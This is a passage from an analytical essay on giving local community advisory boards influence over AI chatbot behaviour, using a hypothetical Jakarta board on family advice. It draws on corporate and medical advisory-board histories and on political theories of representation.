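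The researchers turned these remarks into six scoring guides with a total of 48 yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion for its object. For example, a guide cane needed white sections and could not have a crooked handle. Some criteria expressed preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers can have a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without the participants' help required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person.

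The researchers left out any criterion on which participants strongly disagreed. Participants could not agree about red reflective tape on a cane, for example, so the guide has no criterion for it. That omission does little harm to a picture of a cane, but a guide to family advice written in the same way would leave out the daughter's question. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out disputed criteria risks repeating dominant views.

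A researcher then applied the guides by hand to the workshop images, and the results matched the majority of participants' judgements for more than 80 per cent of the images. The test favoured the guides, because the researchers had used the same judgements to write them. The participants had disagreed on a third of the images.

For the automatic test, GPT-4o used the guides to mark 300 new images, 50 of each object. It agreed with a researcher's marks on 78 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the object. High agreement was easy to reach because most of the images were bad. The researcher accepted only 8 per cent of the braille notetaker images and none of the images of the *Chundan Vallam*, a racing boat from Kerala. For five of the six objects, a program that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did.

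GPT-4o was too lenient with most objects, but it recognised only 22 per cent of the acceptable pictures of *Pallanguzhi*, a board game from Tamil Nadu. Its accuracy also varied greatly between criteria. It agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern. Many of the criteria it handled badly were very important to participants.

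A program that marked family advice could have similar trouble. It could easily check whether an answer mentions an aunt, but it might not notice that the answer treats asking her as a waste of time. Board members should therefore mark a sample by hand and compare their marks with the program's on each criterion. They should look separately at the answers they passed and the ones they failed, because a single agreement figure can hide many of the program's mistakes.

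### The developer's reply and the release

A developer doesn't have to follow a board's recommendation, even if it is precise and comes with good tests. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec, but its own staff approve them. In such a process, a local board's advice would be treated like any other comment unless the board's mandate required the company to reply. In a useful reply, the company would say whether it accepted each recommendation, why, and when the model would change. This is a proposal, and a company could satisfy it by politely refusing every recommendation. But if the company claimed that a rule had made the model's advice to women in danger worse, the board could ask to see the test results.

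Accepting a rule doesn't change the model either. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It admits that training may lag behind the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the rules. A product manager could also release a new version before engineers have trained the Indonesian rule into it.

OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and has published a set of these tests, designed to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples. Such a set could easily leave out Indonesian family disputes, so the board would need to keep testing the model with its own questions. A proposed right would let the board run these questions before release and delay the release if the model failed.

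### Tracing advice to changes

A later update can undo a change the board won. A year on, a member might want to know whether the chatbot still follows the rule and, if not, who decided to change it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, February 2026) proposes answering such questions with a Participation Ledger, a machine-readable record that links people's contributions to changes in an AI system and to tests that anyone with access can repeat.

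In the Indonesian case, the contribution would be the board's recommendation, with its reasons and the terms on which the developer could use it. The developer would link the contribution to the new rule and the retraining, and then to the 250 test questions and their scoring guides. Each time it ran the questions, it would record the model version and the result. If a later version failed, an authorised community representative could issue a "capability voucher" asking for a pause in family advice until the model passed again. The people who wrote the questions could earn credits, which an organisation might exchange for payment.

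A voucher works only where an organisation has agreed to honour it. An Indonesian education ministry that bought the chatbot for schools could write that agreement into its contract, but the contract would not cover the ordinary version that the daughter uses at home.

Staff could also leave advice they had ignored out of the ledger, or link a change only to the contributions that suited them. Mushkani wants each entry to have a digital fingerprint so that an auditor can detect later alterations, but this wouldn't reveal advice that was never recorded. He suggests having community representatives sign changes jointly with the developer, which would make omissions harder. Detailed records might also expose a board member who had spoken up for gay users. The ledger therefore allows pseudonyms and restricted access, though these make independent checking somewhat harder.

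Mushkani presents the ledger as a specification, not a working system, and so far he has checked only that sample entries fit its format. He has better evidence that something like it is needed, from documents on four urban planning projects that combined AI with public participation, several of them his own. Only one project specified how it paid participants, and none fully documented how particular contributions led to particular changes.

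### How much power the board has

Good records would show the Jakarta board what had happened to its advice, but its influence would depend mostly on its powers. Arnstein ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder. From the bottom, the rungs are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She regarded the lowest two as non-participation and the next three as tokenism. Advisory boards appear on more than one rung. Under manipulation, officials used them to win support for plans they had already made. Under placation, members could advise as long as they liked, but officials decided whether the advice was sound.

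| Power | Place on Arnstein's ladder | What the Jakarta board could do | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Consultation, or placation if members have permanent seats | State its view of the family rule | Ignore it |
| To get a reasoned public reply | Placation, because the developer still decides | Expose weak reasons | Refuse, with reasons |
| To delay a release | Partnership, if the developer can't change the terms alone | Gain time to test answers to users in danger | Wait, then release the model |
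| To veto a release | Delegated power | Stop a version that fails those tests | Keep the old version or leave the country |

The power to delay has a precedent in Philadelphia. The city could not send its redevelopment plan to the city council until a residents' organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated any differences. Arnstein classed this as partnership because the residents had negotiated a share in planning and decisions, although the council kept the final say. The residents also had five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses. They got these terms after threatening to organise a protest against the city's application for federal money. A board in Jakarta would have much less leverage over a foreign developer unless a regulator or a large customer supported it.

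A veto lets a board block a change to a model but not make one. If the chatbot already tells Indonesians to put themselves first, a board that vetoes new versions can only keep it that way. Ovadya and colleagues offer a better way to describe how much power participants have, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the public's advice only informs the company, as in Anthropic's consultation, which eventually contributed one clause to the training of a released model. At level 2, participants write a rule that takes effect unless the company amends or rejects it through a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, their decisions are binding. At level 4, a set event such as a new release triggers the process automatically, and at level 5 participants also control when and how decisions are made.

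Giving a board more power might improve its advice as well as its standing. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, a paper on Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, Chang (2026) suggests that developers would find and fix more culturally important errors if communities had real authority over testing and correction. This is plausible because people who can insist on a correction have more reason to look for mistakes, but Chang offers it as a hypothesis for others to test.

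On the other hand, Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to the decisions of an uninformed or unrepresentative group is risky. If most of the Jakarta board's members were elderly men, a veto would let them block a version that gave daughters better advice. Level 2 with the power to impose a short delay seems about right for an unelected board. The family rule would take effect by default, and members would have time to investigate the failures involving users in danger. The developer could still reject a rule that daughters should obey, but only by following the agreed procedure.

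## What advisory boards in technology and medicine have achieved

An agreed procedure protects the Jakarta board only while the developer follows it. Technology companies have been setting up outside boards for about ten years, and several overruled or closed theirs when the board became inconvenient. Medical researchers have worked with community boards for longer and have sometimes measured the results.

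### Boards that companies overruled or closed

The companies chose, or helped to choose, the first members of every board in this table.

| Board | Started | Formal power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | 2016 | Advice | Twitter closed it in December 2022 |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | 2018 | Advice and published reports | Nine members resigned in June 2022 |
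| Google's external AI ethics council | 2019 | Advice | Google closed it after nine days |
| Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable | 2019 | Advice | Still meeting in 2023 |
| TikTok's regional safety councils | 2020 | Advice | TikTok has added more regions |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 2020 | Binding rulings on cases, advice on policy | Has funding up to 2027 |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | 2025 | Advice | Too new to judge |

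Google announced its eight-member external council on 26 March 2019 to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google closed the council on 4 April, before it met.

The employees had a reasonable complaint, since a seat on an ethics council is an honour as well as a chance to be heard. But a developer would have the same problem in Jakarta, probably in a worse form. A board that reflected Indonesian opinion would include some people whose views about gay people the developer's staff found intolerable, and it would stop reflecting Indonesian opinion if the developer kept them out.

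Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, made more use of its board. In 2019 the members advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Axon soon paused the project amid public criticism, but nine members resigned anyway because the company had bypassed them.

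Even the board's success with face recognition did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Axon had followed the board's advice for six years but had kept the right to reverse its decision.

Twitter's council grew to about 100 groups, many of which worked on child safety, suicide prevention or human rights. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. That December, shortly before a scheduled meeting with Twitter's staff, the members got an email saying the council no longer existed. They had no contract or charter that would have let them object.

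### Boards that only advise

Google's roundtable has attracted less attention than its ethics council and lasted much longer. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of specialists from universities and non-profit organisations, in subjects such as education, law and economic development. Google pays them, and its product teams bring them early work, including failures the teams already know about. The roundtable has no veto and no formal role in Google's decisions, although the company's reviewers do refer some teams to it.

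Some teams asked the members to approve methods of estimating users' demographic traits, to check whether a product worked equally well for every group. The members replied that the deeper problem was whether people trusted a big technology company with such data. The advice was useful because better estimates wouldn't have solved that problem, but Smith-Loud and colleagues don't report what the teams did next. They list changes that the roundtable's advice may lead to, such as new test data or dropping a harmful use, without saying how often any of them happened. Nine of the paper's seventeen authors worked at Google and the others came from outside organisations that took part, so they all had a stake in the roundtable's success.

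Of these boards, TikTok's councils come closest to being local. The company set up councils for the United States and for Asia and the Pacific in 2020, added one for Europe in 2021, and later covered other regions, including sub-Saharan Africa. These regions are still broad, and a council for one that includes both Japan and Indonesia can't know much about families in Surabaya. The members are mostly academics and people from child-safety or digital-rights groups. TikTok publishes their names and a general description of the subjects they discuss. Unlike Meta, it doesn't publish each piece of advice with its reply, so outsiders can't tell whether the councils have much influence.

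AI laboratories have begun to appoint boards too. In October 2025, OpenAI named eight experts to its council on well-being, most of them researchers in psychology, psychiatry or related fields who work in the United States. OpenAI had already consulted several of them about how to word alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a council on national security and the public sector, whose members are mainly former American politicians and officials.

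Neither council's remit includes culture, and no leading laboratory is widely known to have a board that advises on one country's norms, though a less public one may exist. Culture still affects the councils' work. An alert that brings help to a teenager in one family could endanger a teenager in another, such as the gay 15-year-old in the earlier example, and a psychiatrist in Boston may not know how common each kind of family is in Indonesia.

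### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has by far the most power of these bodies, and the best records. The company, then called Facebook, announced it in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and criticism of the company's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to rule on whether a post should stay up. Meta must obey the ruling unless doing so could break the law, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta can refuse to make them, but it must respond publicly within 60 days.

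Meta pays for the Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed. It can't remove members either, and since April 2023 it has had no part in choosing new ones. Twitter's council had none of these protections. However, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, describes the Board's operations as fully funded only up to 2027. After that, the Board will need new funding, and Meta is the obvious source.

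The Board has done some of its best work on expressions that Meta had misread, much as the chatbots misread *malu*. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous people. This led to more removals than any other word. The Board pointed out that *shaheed* has several meanings and isn't always praise, and Meta adopted most of its recommendations. The number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5 per cent. In another case, Meta agreed to allow an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" but in context meant something closer to "down with Khamenei". Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 per cent on the same pages, groups and accounts. Neither figure has a comparison group, so events in the news may explain part of both increases.

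Changes to procedure have helped more people. Meta now tells users which rule a removed post broke. It also tells them when a government asked for the removal and, if the law allows, which part of the government. Louise Turner of Meta reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) that such notices became 9 per cent more common on Facebook and 16 per cent more common on Instagram over one year.

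How much of the Board's advice Meta has taken is harder to establish, because the published figures count different things. The Board's five-year review says Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. A year earlier, the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave 74 per cent of 317, but that total included recommendations still in progress and work that Meta said it was already doing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the newest figure, 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025. This includes recommendations that Meta had promised only to explore "the feasibility of implementing".

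Unfinished work makes up a large part of some of these totals. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 with no further updates. These are fewer than a third of all the recommendations, so the list doesn't give an overall completion rate. But the "80 per cent" figure does not mean that Meta had finished 80 per cent of the work.

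A percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight. Meta agreed to tell users which rule they had broken, which is easy to do and embarrasses nobody, but it has not published the potentially very embarrassing data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on violence. In September 2026, Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reported that Meta had not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling AI content.

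Meta can also change the rules the Board applies, and the Board can't stop it. In January 2025, Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill, among other changes. The Board responded that April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By then the new rules had been in force for three months. A Jakarta board that could rule on individual complaints but not on the model's constitution would have the same weakness.

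The Oversight Board had 20 members in 2026. Based on the countries listed in its *Get to Know Our Board Members*, five come from the United States. Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and the Asia-Pacific region have three each, while Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia have two each. Most are lawyers, academics, journalists or human rights campaigners. India, which has more Facebook users than any other country, has one member. Indonesia also has one, Endy Bayuni, a senior editor at The Jakarta Post. He probably knows a great deal about Indonesian politics and religion, but the Board judges cases by international human rights law, so his job is not to speak for Indonesians.

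### Community boards in medical research

In the 1980s, people with AIDS in the United States demanded a say in drug trials, and community advisory boards later became a normal part of HIV research. A typical board has perhaps a dozen local members, who comment on a study's plan and consent form and also explain the study to their neighbours. The researchers usually recruit the members, train them and pay their expenses.

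Such boards often ask for simpler consent forms, on the reasonable assumption that local people know which words will confuse their neighbours. When Guarino, Elbourne and colleagues (2006) tested a similar idea in *Consumer involvement in consent document development*, participants understood a consent document that a group of veterans had helped to develop about as well as one that the researchers had written. The test was part of a trial of treatments for 1,092 veterans of the Gulf War, in which medical centres were randomly assigned one of the two documents.

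That is only one trial, and American veterans may have had little trouble with the researchers' English. The veterans' help might have made more difference if the original document had been a poor translation. But the result is a reason not to assume that a form, or a chatbot's answer, is clearer because community members worked on it.

The evidence on recruitment is a little better. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials*, combined the results of studies that compared recruitment with and without such involvement. Involving patients or the public raised the odds that someone would enrol by 16%. If 20 in every 100 people invited would otherwise have enrolled, this would increase the number to 22 or 23. The effect appeared to be larger when the people involved had lived with the illness themselves,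 but that comparison was exploratory. Many of the studies also made other changes, so involvement may not account for the whole effect. The results for keeping participants in a trial were too uncertain to draw a conclusion.

Evidence about trust comes mostly from interviews and from researchers' accounts of their own projects. Brett, Staniszewska and colleagues (2014) reviewed 66 studies in *Mapping the impact of patient and public involvement on health and social care research*. Most reported benefits, such as more relevant questions and better access to participants, but the reviewers found that the studies often described the involvement and its effects poorly. Researchers are also more likely to write about a board that went well. Higher enrolment doesn't prove trust, since a board can help recruit people who don't fully understand the risks.

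In many countries, boards and the people they are meant to help complain that researchers consult them after making the important decisions. In 2004, researchers planned to test tenofovir, a drug that might prevent HIV infection, on 960 sex workers in Cambodia. A sex workers' organisation complained about poor consultation and demanded long-term insurance against harm from the drug. Cambodia's prime minister stopped the trial before it began. In guidelines published in 2007, UNAIDS and the HIV-prevention group AVAC told researchers to involve communities from the design stage onwards.

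Another complaint is that it is unclear what a board may decide. *The role of community advisory boards in health research* (Reddy, Buchanan and colleagues, 2010) found that people involved with the boards of HIV vaccine trials in South Africa disagreed about whether the boards existed mainly to help the research or to protect and benefit the community. These aims conflict when a board thinks a trial is too risky, because a member who warns the neighbours makes recruitment harder.

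Boards also depend on the researchers they advise. Zhao, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Forming and implementing community advisory boards in low- and middle-income countries*, list unclear roles and a lack of independence among the recurring difficulties. On the border between Thailand and Myanmar, a malaria research unit set up a board in 2009 for a population that included many migrants and refugees. The unit also ran some of the area's few free clinics, so any board member whose family used them had an obvious reason not to be too critical, though the board may still have given excellent advice.

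### What carries over to AI models

A medical board has power that the Jakarta board would lack. A trial can't go ahead without volunteers, and researchers risk losing them if the community turns against the trial. A chatbot company doesn't need anyone's consent to change its default advice on families, and most of the daughter's neighbours would not know it had done so.

Meta's board shows how a company can limit its own power. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that AI companies set up outside bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms for members and published decisions that the company must reply to. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of Meta's board, so they are hardly neutral, but the histories of Twitter's and Axon's boards support their recommendations. They also criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has appointed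 a majority of the company's directors. The trust has more formal power than any of the advisory boards in technology, but its governing agreement is secret and shareholders can override it in ways that outsiders don't fully understand. A board needs published rules as well as power, so that outsiders can tell when the company breaks them.

The Oversight Board's binding power would be much harder to copy. When the Board orders Meta to restore a post, Meta restores it, and anyone can check that the post is back. A ruling that a chatbot gave the daughter bad advice would change nothing by itself, because the chatbot writes a new answer for each user. To change its answers to later users, the developer would have to alter its instructions or retrain it. At Meta, the Board can only recommend changes of that kind, and the company may refuse. The Board has issued a little over 200 decisions since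 January 2021, fewer than one a week, while people post billions of items on Meta's platforms every day, so even on those platforms it has to rely on recommendations to affect most users.

A binding rule for a chatbot would therefore have to cover a pattern of answers. For instance, the developer could agree not to release a model in Indonesia unless it passed at least 95 per cent of the board's questions from users in danger. Such a rule is closer to a safety standard than to a court ruling, and the board would need technical help to set it sensibly.

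The effect of a board's advice is also harder to trace in a model than in a consent form, where anyone can compare the drafts from before and after. In the invented test described earlier, the share of ordinary family disputes that the model handled as the board wanted rose from 31 to 74 per cent after training. Some of that rise might have come from other changes made at the same time. The developer could check by training a second copy in the same way but without the board's rule. If that copy scored 45 per cent, the rule would account for 29 of the 43 percentage points. Developers can often afford this second run for post-training.

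The developer could also use the two copies to run a kind of experiment rare in medicine, giving each version to a random half of the Indonesian users who agreed to take part and asking them a month later how the dispute had turned out. Their answers would be more useful than ratings given straight after a conversation, though they would still leave out the father, who never used the chatbot.

A board can do some of this work without the developer's permission. For its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, the Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, although it has no authority over four of the five companies. It found the models significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. A Jakarta board with its own money and test questions could keep publishing such results even after the developer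 closed it.

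## Whether a board can represent a diverse population

A Jakarta board that publishes test results only has to be right about the model. If its members also say that Indonesians want the chatbot to leave family decisions to the user, they are claiming to speak for more than 280 million people, most of whom have never heard of them. Political theorists disagree about what entitles someone to speak for others, but under nearly all their theories, a board has a weak claim to do so if the developer appoints and pays its members and can dismiss them.

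### Who appoints the members and who can remove them

Most discussions start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin distinguished what representatives do from their formal position, which depends on authorisation and accountability. People authorise a representative by giving her the right to act for them, and hold her to account by demanding reasons or punishing her for acting badly. In an election, the same voters do both, because they give a politician the job and can later take it away.

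The members of the Jakarta board can also be removed, but by the developer that appointed them. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane listed seven ways of holding international bodies to account, including a superior's power to remove people, a funder's power to withhold money and the threat of a bad reputation. The developer could remove the board's members or withhold its funding. Indonesians could at most damage the members' reputations, and only if they knew who the members were.

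Pitkin also thought that a representative must act in people's interests "in a manner responsive to them". An appointed board member could do this. A family counsellor, for example, might talk to women who had fled violent homes, then press the developer to improve the model's answers to users in danger. But those women could not make her continue, or replace her if she stopped. She would also have little guidance when her own judgement differed from popular opinion. An elected politician can at least say that voters knew her views when they chose her.

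Jane Mansbridge, another political scientist, has defended a form of accountability that relies less on punishment. If people choose a representative who already wants what they want, she can be accountable mostly by explaining her decisions and answering questions, and they rarely need to threaten her. Board members could explain their decisions and answer questions at public meetings in Surabaya and Medan. However, this approach works because people choose their own representative. If the developer chooses the board members, the same reasoning suggests that they will tend to want what the developer wants.

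### When shared experience helps

A developer might reply that its board is still representative because the members resemble other Indonesians. Political theorists call this descriptive representation, which covers shared experience as well as visible traits such as sex or skin colour. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) supports it in some circumstances.

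Her argument depends on the difference between discussing a question and voting on it. A right-handed politician who fears losing left-handed people's support can vote for their interests. But in a discussion of how to design surgical instruments, a left-handed member may raise a difficulty that nobody else has noticed.

Shared experience is especially useful in discussion when a group distrusts outsiders or when its members have not yet worked out what they want. Both conditions probably apply to family advice from chatbots. Few Indonesians have a settled opinion about how a chatbot should handle a quarrel with a father, and a woman who left home for a job may see harm in an answer that a professor would approve. Mansbridge adds that descriptive representatives can show that a group once treated as unfit to rule is able to rule, and can make government more legitimate to people who have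 suffered discrimination. An advisory board would do much less of either, since its members do not govern and few Indonesians would recognise them.

One person can in theory present a group's perspective in a discussion, but Mansbridge thinks disadvantaged groups often need several, because people develop ideas together and find it easier to state an unpopular view if they have company. More importantly, members of a group disagree. She thought Congress represented African Americans better with both William Gray, who did not back the Black Caucus's alternative budget, and George Crockett, who condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa, than with only one of them. If the Jakarta board had only one young woman, the other members could easily treat her opinion as that of young Indonesian women in general, although some young women think daughters should obey their fathers.

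A board member will not necessarily act for the people she resembles. Mansbridge cites research on New Hampshire in the 1970s, where most women in the state legislature did not see themselves as acting for women. She was also writing mainly about elected bodies, where voters can remove a member who resembles them but serves them badly. Members of the Jakarta board would resemble the people they represent, but voters could not remove them.

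### Representation as a claim

Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), was more hopeful about unelected representatives. He treated representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, which may accept or reject it. For example, the developer might present its board as the voice of Indonesian families. That claim describes the families as well as the board, and real families may not recognise themselves in the description.

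On Saward's account, it matters who has accepted the claim. Journalists, regulators and the developer's own staff might all accept that the board speaks for Indonesian families before any Indonesian family has heard of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saward thought the people represented should have the final say and be able to judge the claim under reasonable conditions. He also considered whether claimants seemed independent, "owing nothing troubling in terms of money or backing to others". A board paid by the developer would have difficulty meeting that standard.

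The developer could show Indonesian users the board's family rule and ask whether they accept the board as their representative. That would be better than never asking, but most people would dismiss the notice without reading it, and the board would continue whatever the others answered. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* identifies the general problem that if unelected representatives create their own constituency, neither earlier authorisation nor later accountability constrains them.

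*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people unlike oneself or less privileged. One of its examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. A group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for Native writers to be heard, and she agreed. A board of distinguished anthropologists could likewise make it harder for Indonesian women without titles to be heard.

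Alcoff accepted that people may sometimes speak for others, since keeping quiet can leave an injustice in place. She wanted them to ask why they wish to speak, how their own position shapes what they say, whom they answer to and what effect their words will have. The last question seems the most useful to a board. A cleric who tells the developer that Indonesian daughters consult their fathers may be right about most of them, but the chatbot might then advise a daughter to consult a father who hits her. Asking these questions can make board members more careful, but it can't give them any authority, because they would be judging themselves.

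### What a board of 12 would look like

Suppose the developer stops choosing and draws 12 adults at random from the whole population. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, each seat has a 95 per cent chance of going to someone else, so the chance that the board contains nobody from the group is:

(1 − 0.05)^12 ≈ 0.54

The board is therefore slightly more likely than not to have no members from the group. The chance that it has at least two, so that neither has to speak for the group alone, is only about 12 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one member from the group, the developer would need a board of 59 people, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is no more than 0.05.

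A random board can also get the majority wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of the public wants the chatbot to present both views of a family dispute and 40 per cent wants it to defer to elders. The chance that exactly k of the 12 members hold the minority view is:

P(k) = C(12, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(12 − k)

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from 12. Adding the results for 7 to 12 members shows that the minority view wins a majority of seats about 16 per cent of the time, and the result for 6 members shows that it ties about 18 per cent of the time. The public's preferred option therefore wins only about two times in three.

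A developer that appoints the board can make sure it includes someone from a small group, but appointing members replaces this chance error with selection bias. Suppose the developer's staff draw members at random from their own contacts, 80 per cent of whom hold a view that only 40 per cent of the public holds. The table compares the two methods.

| Members | Random draw: nobody from a 5% group | Random draw: minority view wins | Random draw: tie | Drawn from contacts: minority view wins |
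|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 16% | 18% | 98% |
| 24 | 29% | 11% | 10% | Over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 6% | Impossible | Over 99% |

Adding members makes the random board more accurate but only makes the appointed board's wrong result more certain. Two appointed boards would probably also agree, and the developer could mistake this for evidence that they are right. Staff can't simply correct for the difference between their contacts and the public, because they don't know how large it is.

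Random selection also reduces skill. Mansbridge thinks a national legislature chosen by lot would probably have less ability and expertise than an elected one, though she doubts it would be hopelessly worse. By contrast, adding members from an excluded group should sacrifice almost no talent if they were excluded for reasons unrelated to the work. That is usually true of an advisory board, since being unknown to the developer's staff doesn't make someone a poor judge of family advice.

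### Elite capture and reserved seats

Board members from an excluded group may still be among its most privileged. Elite capture happens when a group's better-off or better-connected members come to speak for the whole group. Economists first used the term for local leaders who took aid intended for everyone, and the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò extended it to attention and influence in *Elite Capture* (2022). He argued that people get to take part in decisions because of their schooling, money and connections. Deferring to them because they share an identity with people who are left out can strengthen the group's elite and do little for everyone else. If the Jakarta board met in English on weekday afternoons, a professor from a poor region could attend as its representative, but a factory worker from the same region could not.

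Capture sometimes does little harm. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2013), the economists Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied welfare programmes in Indonesian villages. Formal leaders and their relatives were more likely to receive benefits than equally poor neighbours, but ending this would have increased the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1 per cent, partly because these leaders' families were only about 9 per cent richer than other people. Members of a board in Jakarta would differ much more from most Indonesians. It is also harder to notice that someone has misreported a community's values than that a village head's relative has received rice meant for someone else.

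Reserved seats are the usual remedy, but somebody has to decide which groups get them. In 1981, James Morone and Theodore Marmor mocked an American law that required citizens on health advisory boards to be broadly representative of the local population, asking whether this included left-handers and redheads. Mansbridge answers that a perspective belongs in a discussion if it is relevant to the decision. To decide which groups have a special claim to seats, she would ask whether the selection process keeps them out, whether they believe they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever made it difficult for them to do so. Followers of Indonesia's indigenous religions would be good candidates, since they could not record their faith on their identity cards until after a court ruling in 2017.

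Mansbridge also warns that reserving seats can encourage essentialism, the belief that everyone in a group shares the same nature. Her approach reduces this risk because it justifies seats by the group's history. But a reserved seat may still go to the group's best-educated man, and a board that tried to prevent this by reserving seats for subgroups would soon run out. Dividing Indonesians by the six officially recognised religions, two sexes and three age groups produces 36 categories for 12 seats.

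Reserved seats also distort votes. If a 12-seat board reserved one seat for each of the six religions and Muslims also held the other six, the five minority religions would have 5 seats, or 42 per cent, although their followers make up about 13 per cent of the population. This arrangement helps a board hear different experiences but makes its votes a poor measure of public opinion. Táíwò put more hope in building institutions that ordinary members of a group control than in choosing better people to defer to.

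### The same few spokespeople

In May 2023, 53 people met to discuss research on how technology affects communities. About half were computing researchers, and the rest were community members or advocates. In *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report*, Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024) describe a common complaint that researchers keep asking the same few people to speak for a whole group. These people's opinions may be closer to what the researchers expect than to what the group thinks. Others had given unpaid advice that researchers ignored. Researchers had named one participant's organisation as a collaborator in a funding proposal without ever contacting it.

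The report gives no figures for how often this happens, and the organisers deliberately invited nobody from industry or government. But a developer could easily fall into the same habit, because someone who needs advice on Indonesian families by Friday will probably call the person who answered last time, spoke good English and was pleasant to work with.

To bring in people its staff don't know, the developer could let outside groups nominate board members for a single fixed term. A network of women's shelters might nominate one member, and a union of migrant workers another. However, the developer could still influence who sits on the board by choosing which groups make nominations.

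Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, describe how representation failed in Ugandan consultations for REDD+, a United Nations programme to reduce emissions from deforestation. The non-governmental organisations running them divided local people into "communities" such as bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, then invited people to represent each one. No group had given these people a mandate to represent it. A developer might similarly invent a constituency of "Indonesian young people" and ask a student society at an expensive university to choose who represents them.

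Genuine organisations have elites too, so the union may send its chairman of 20 years. Fixed terms may force a member to leave just as she has learned enough about training and testing to challenge the engineers. The developer's staff stay on, so they gain influence whenever an experienced member leaves. Ending members' terms in different years would reduce this problem.

### Members who cannot safely disagree

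On some subjects, the people a board most needs to hear from would take a risk by speaking. A member in the United Arab Emirates who said a government chatbot should report criticism of the ruling family could face prosecution. Other members might then keep quiet.

Governments aren't the only cause of such silence. Townsend and Lupin discuss interviews with Aboriginal civil servants in Australia. One man's colleagues treated his opinions as an Aboriginal perspective even after he told them he did not represent anyone, and he eventually responded with a "blank face". Townsend and Lupin compare his response to the reluctance of some African Americans to discuss domestic violence, because listeners might take it as confirming stereotypes about Black men. An Indonesian woman might hesitate for a similar reason to describe a violent father to a developer's American staff.

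Published dissents would show outsiders that the board had disagreed, and members could leave them unsigned. But on a board of 12, readers might easily guess who had written a dissent about gay users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin thinks there can be good reason to let an outsider speak for a group if a member who spoke would have to reveal something dangerous about themselves. For example, a doctor abroad could pass on what gay patients had told her about a chatbot's answers.

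This protects the patients but makes the doctor's account harder to check, and a hostile government will call it foreign interference. The developer should put members' safety before openness. It should also not treat a unanimous vote as evidence of public agreement if a member could go to prison for dissenting.

### Members closer to the company than to their community

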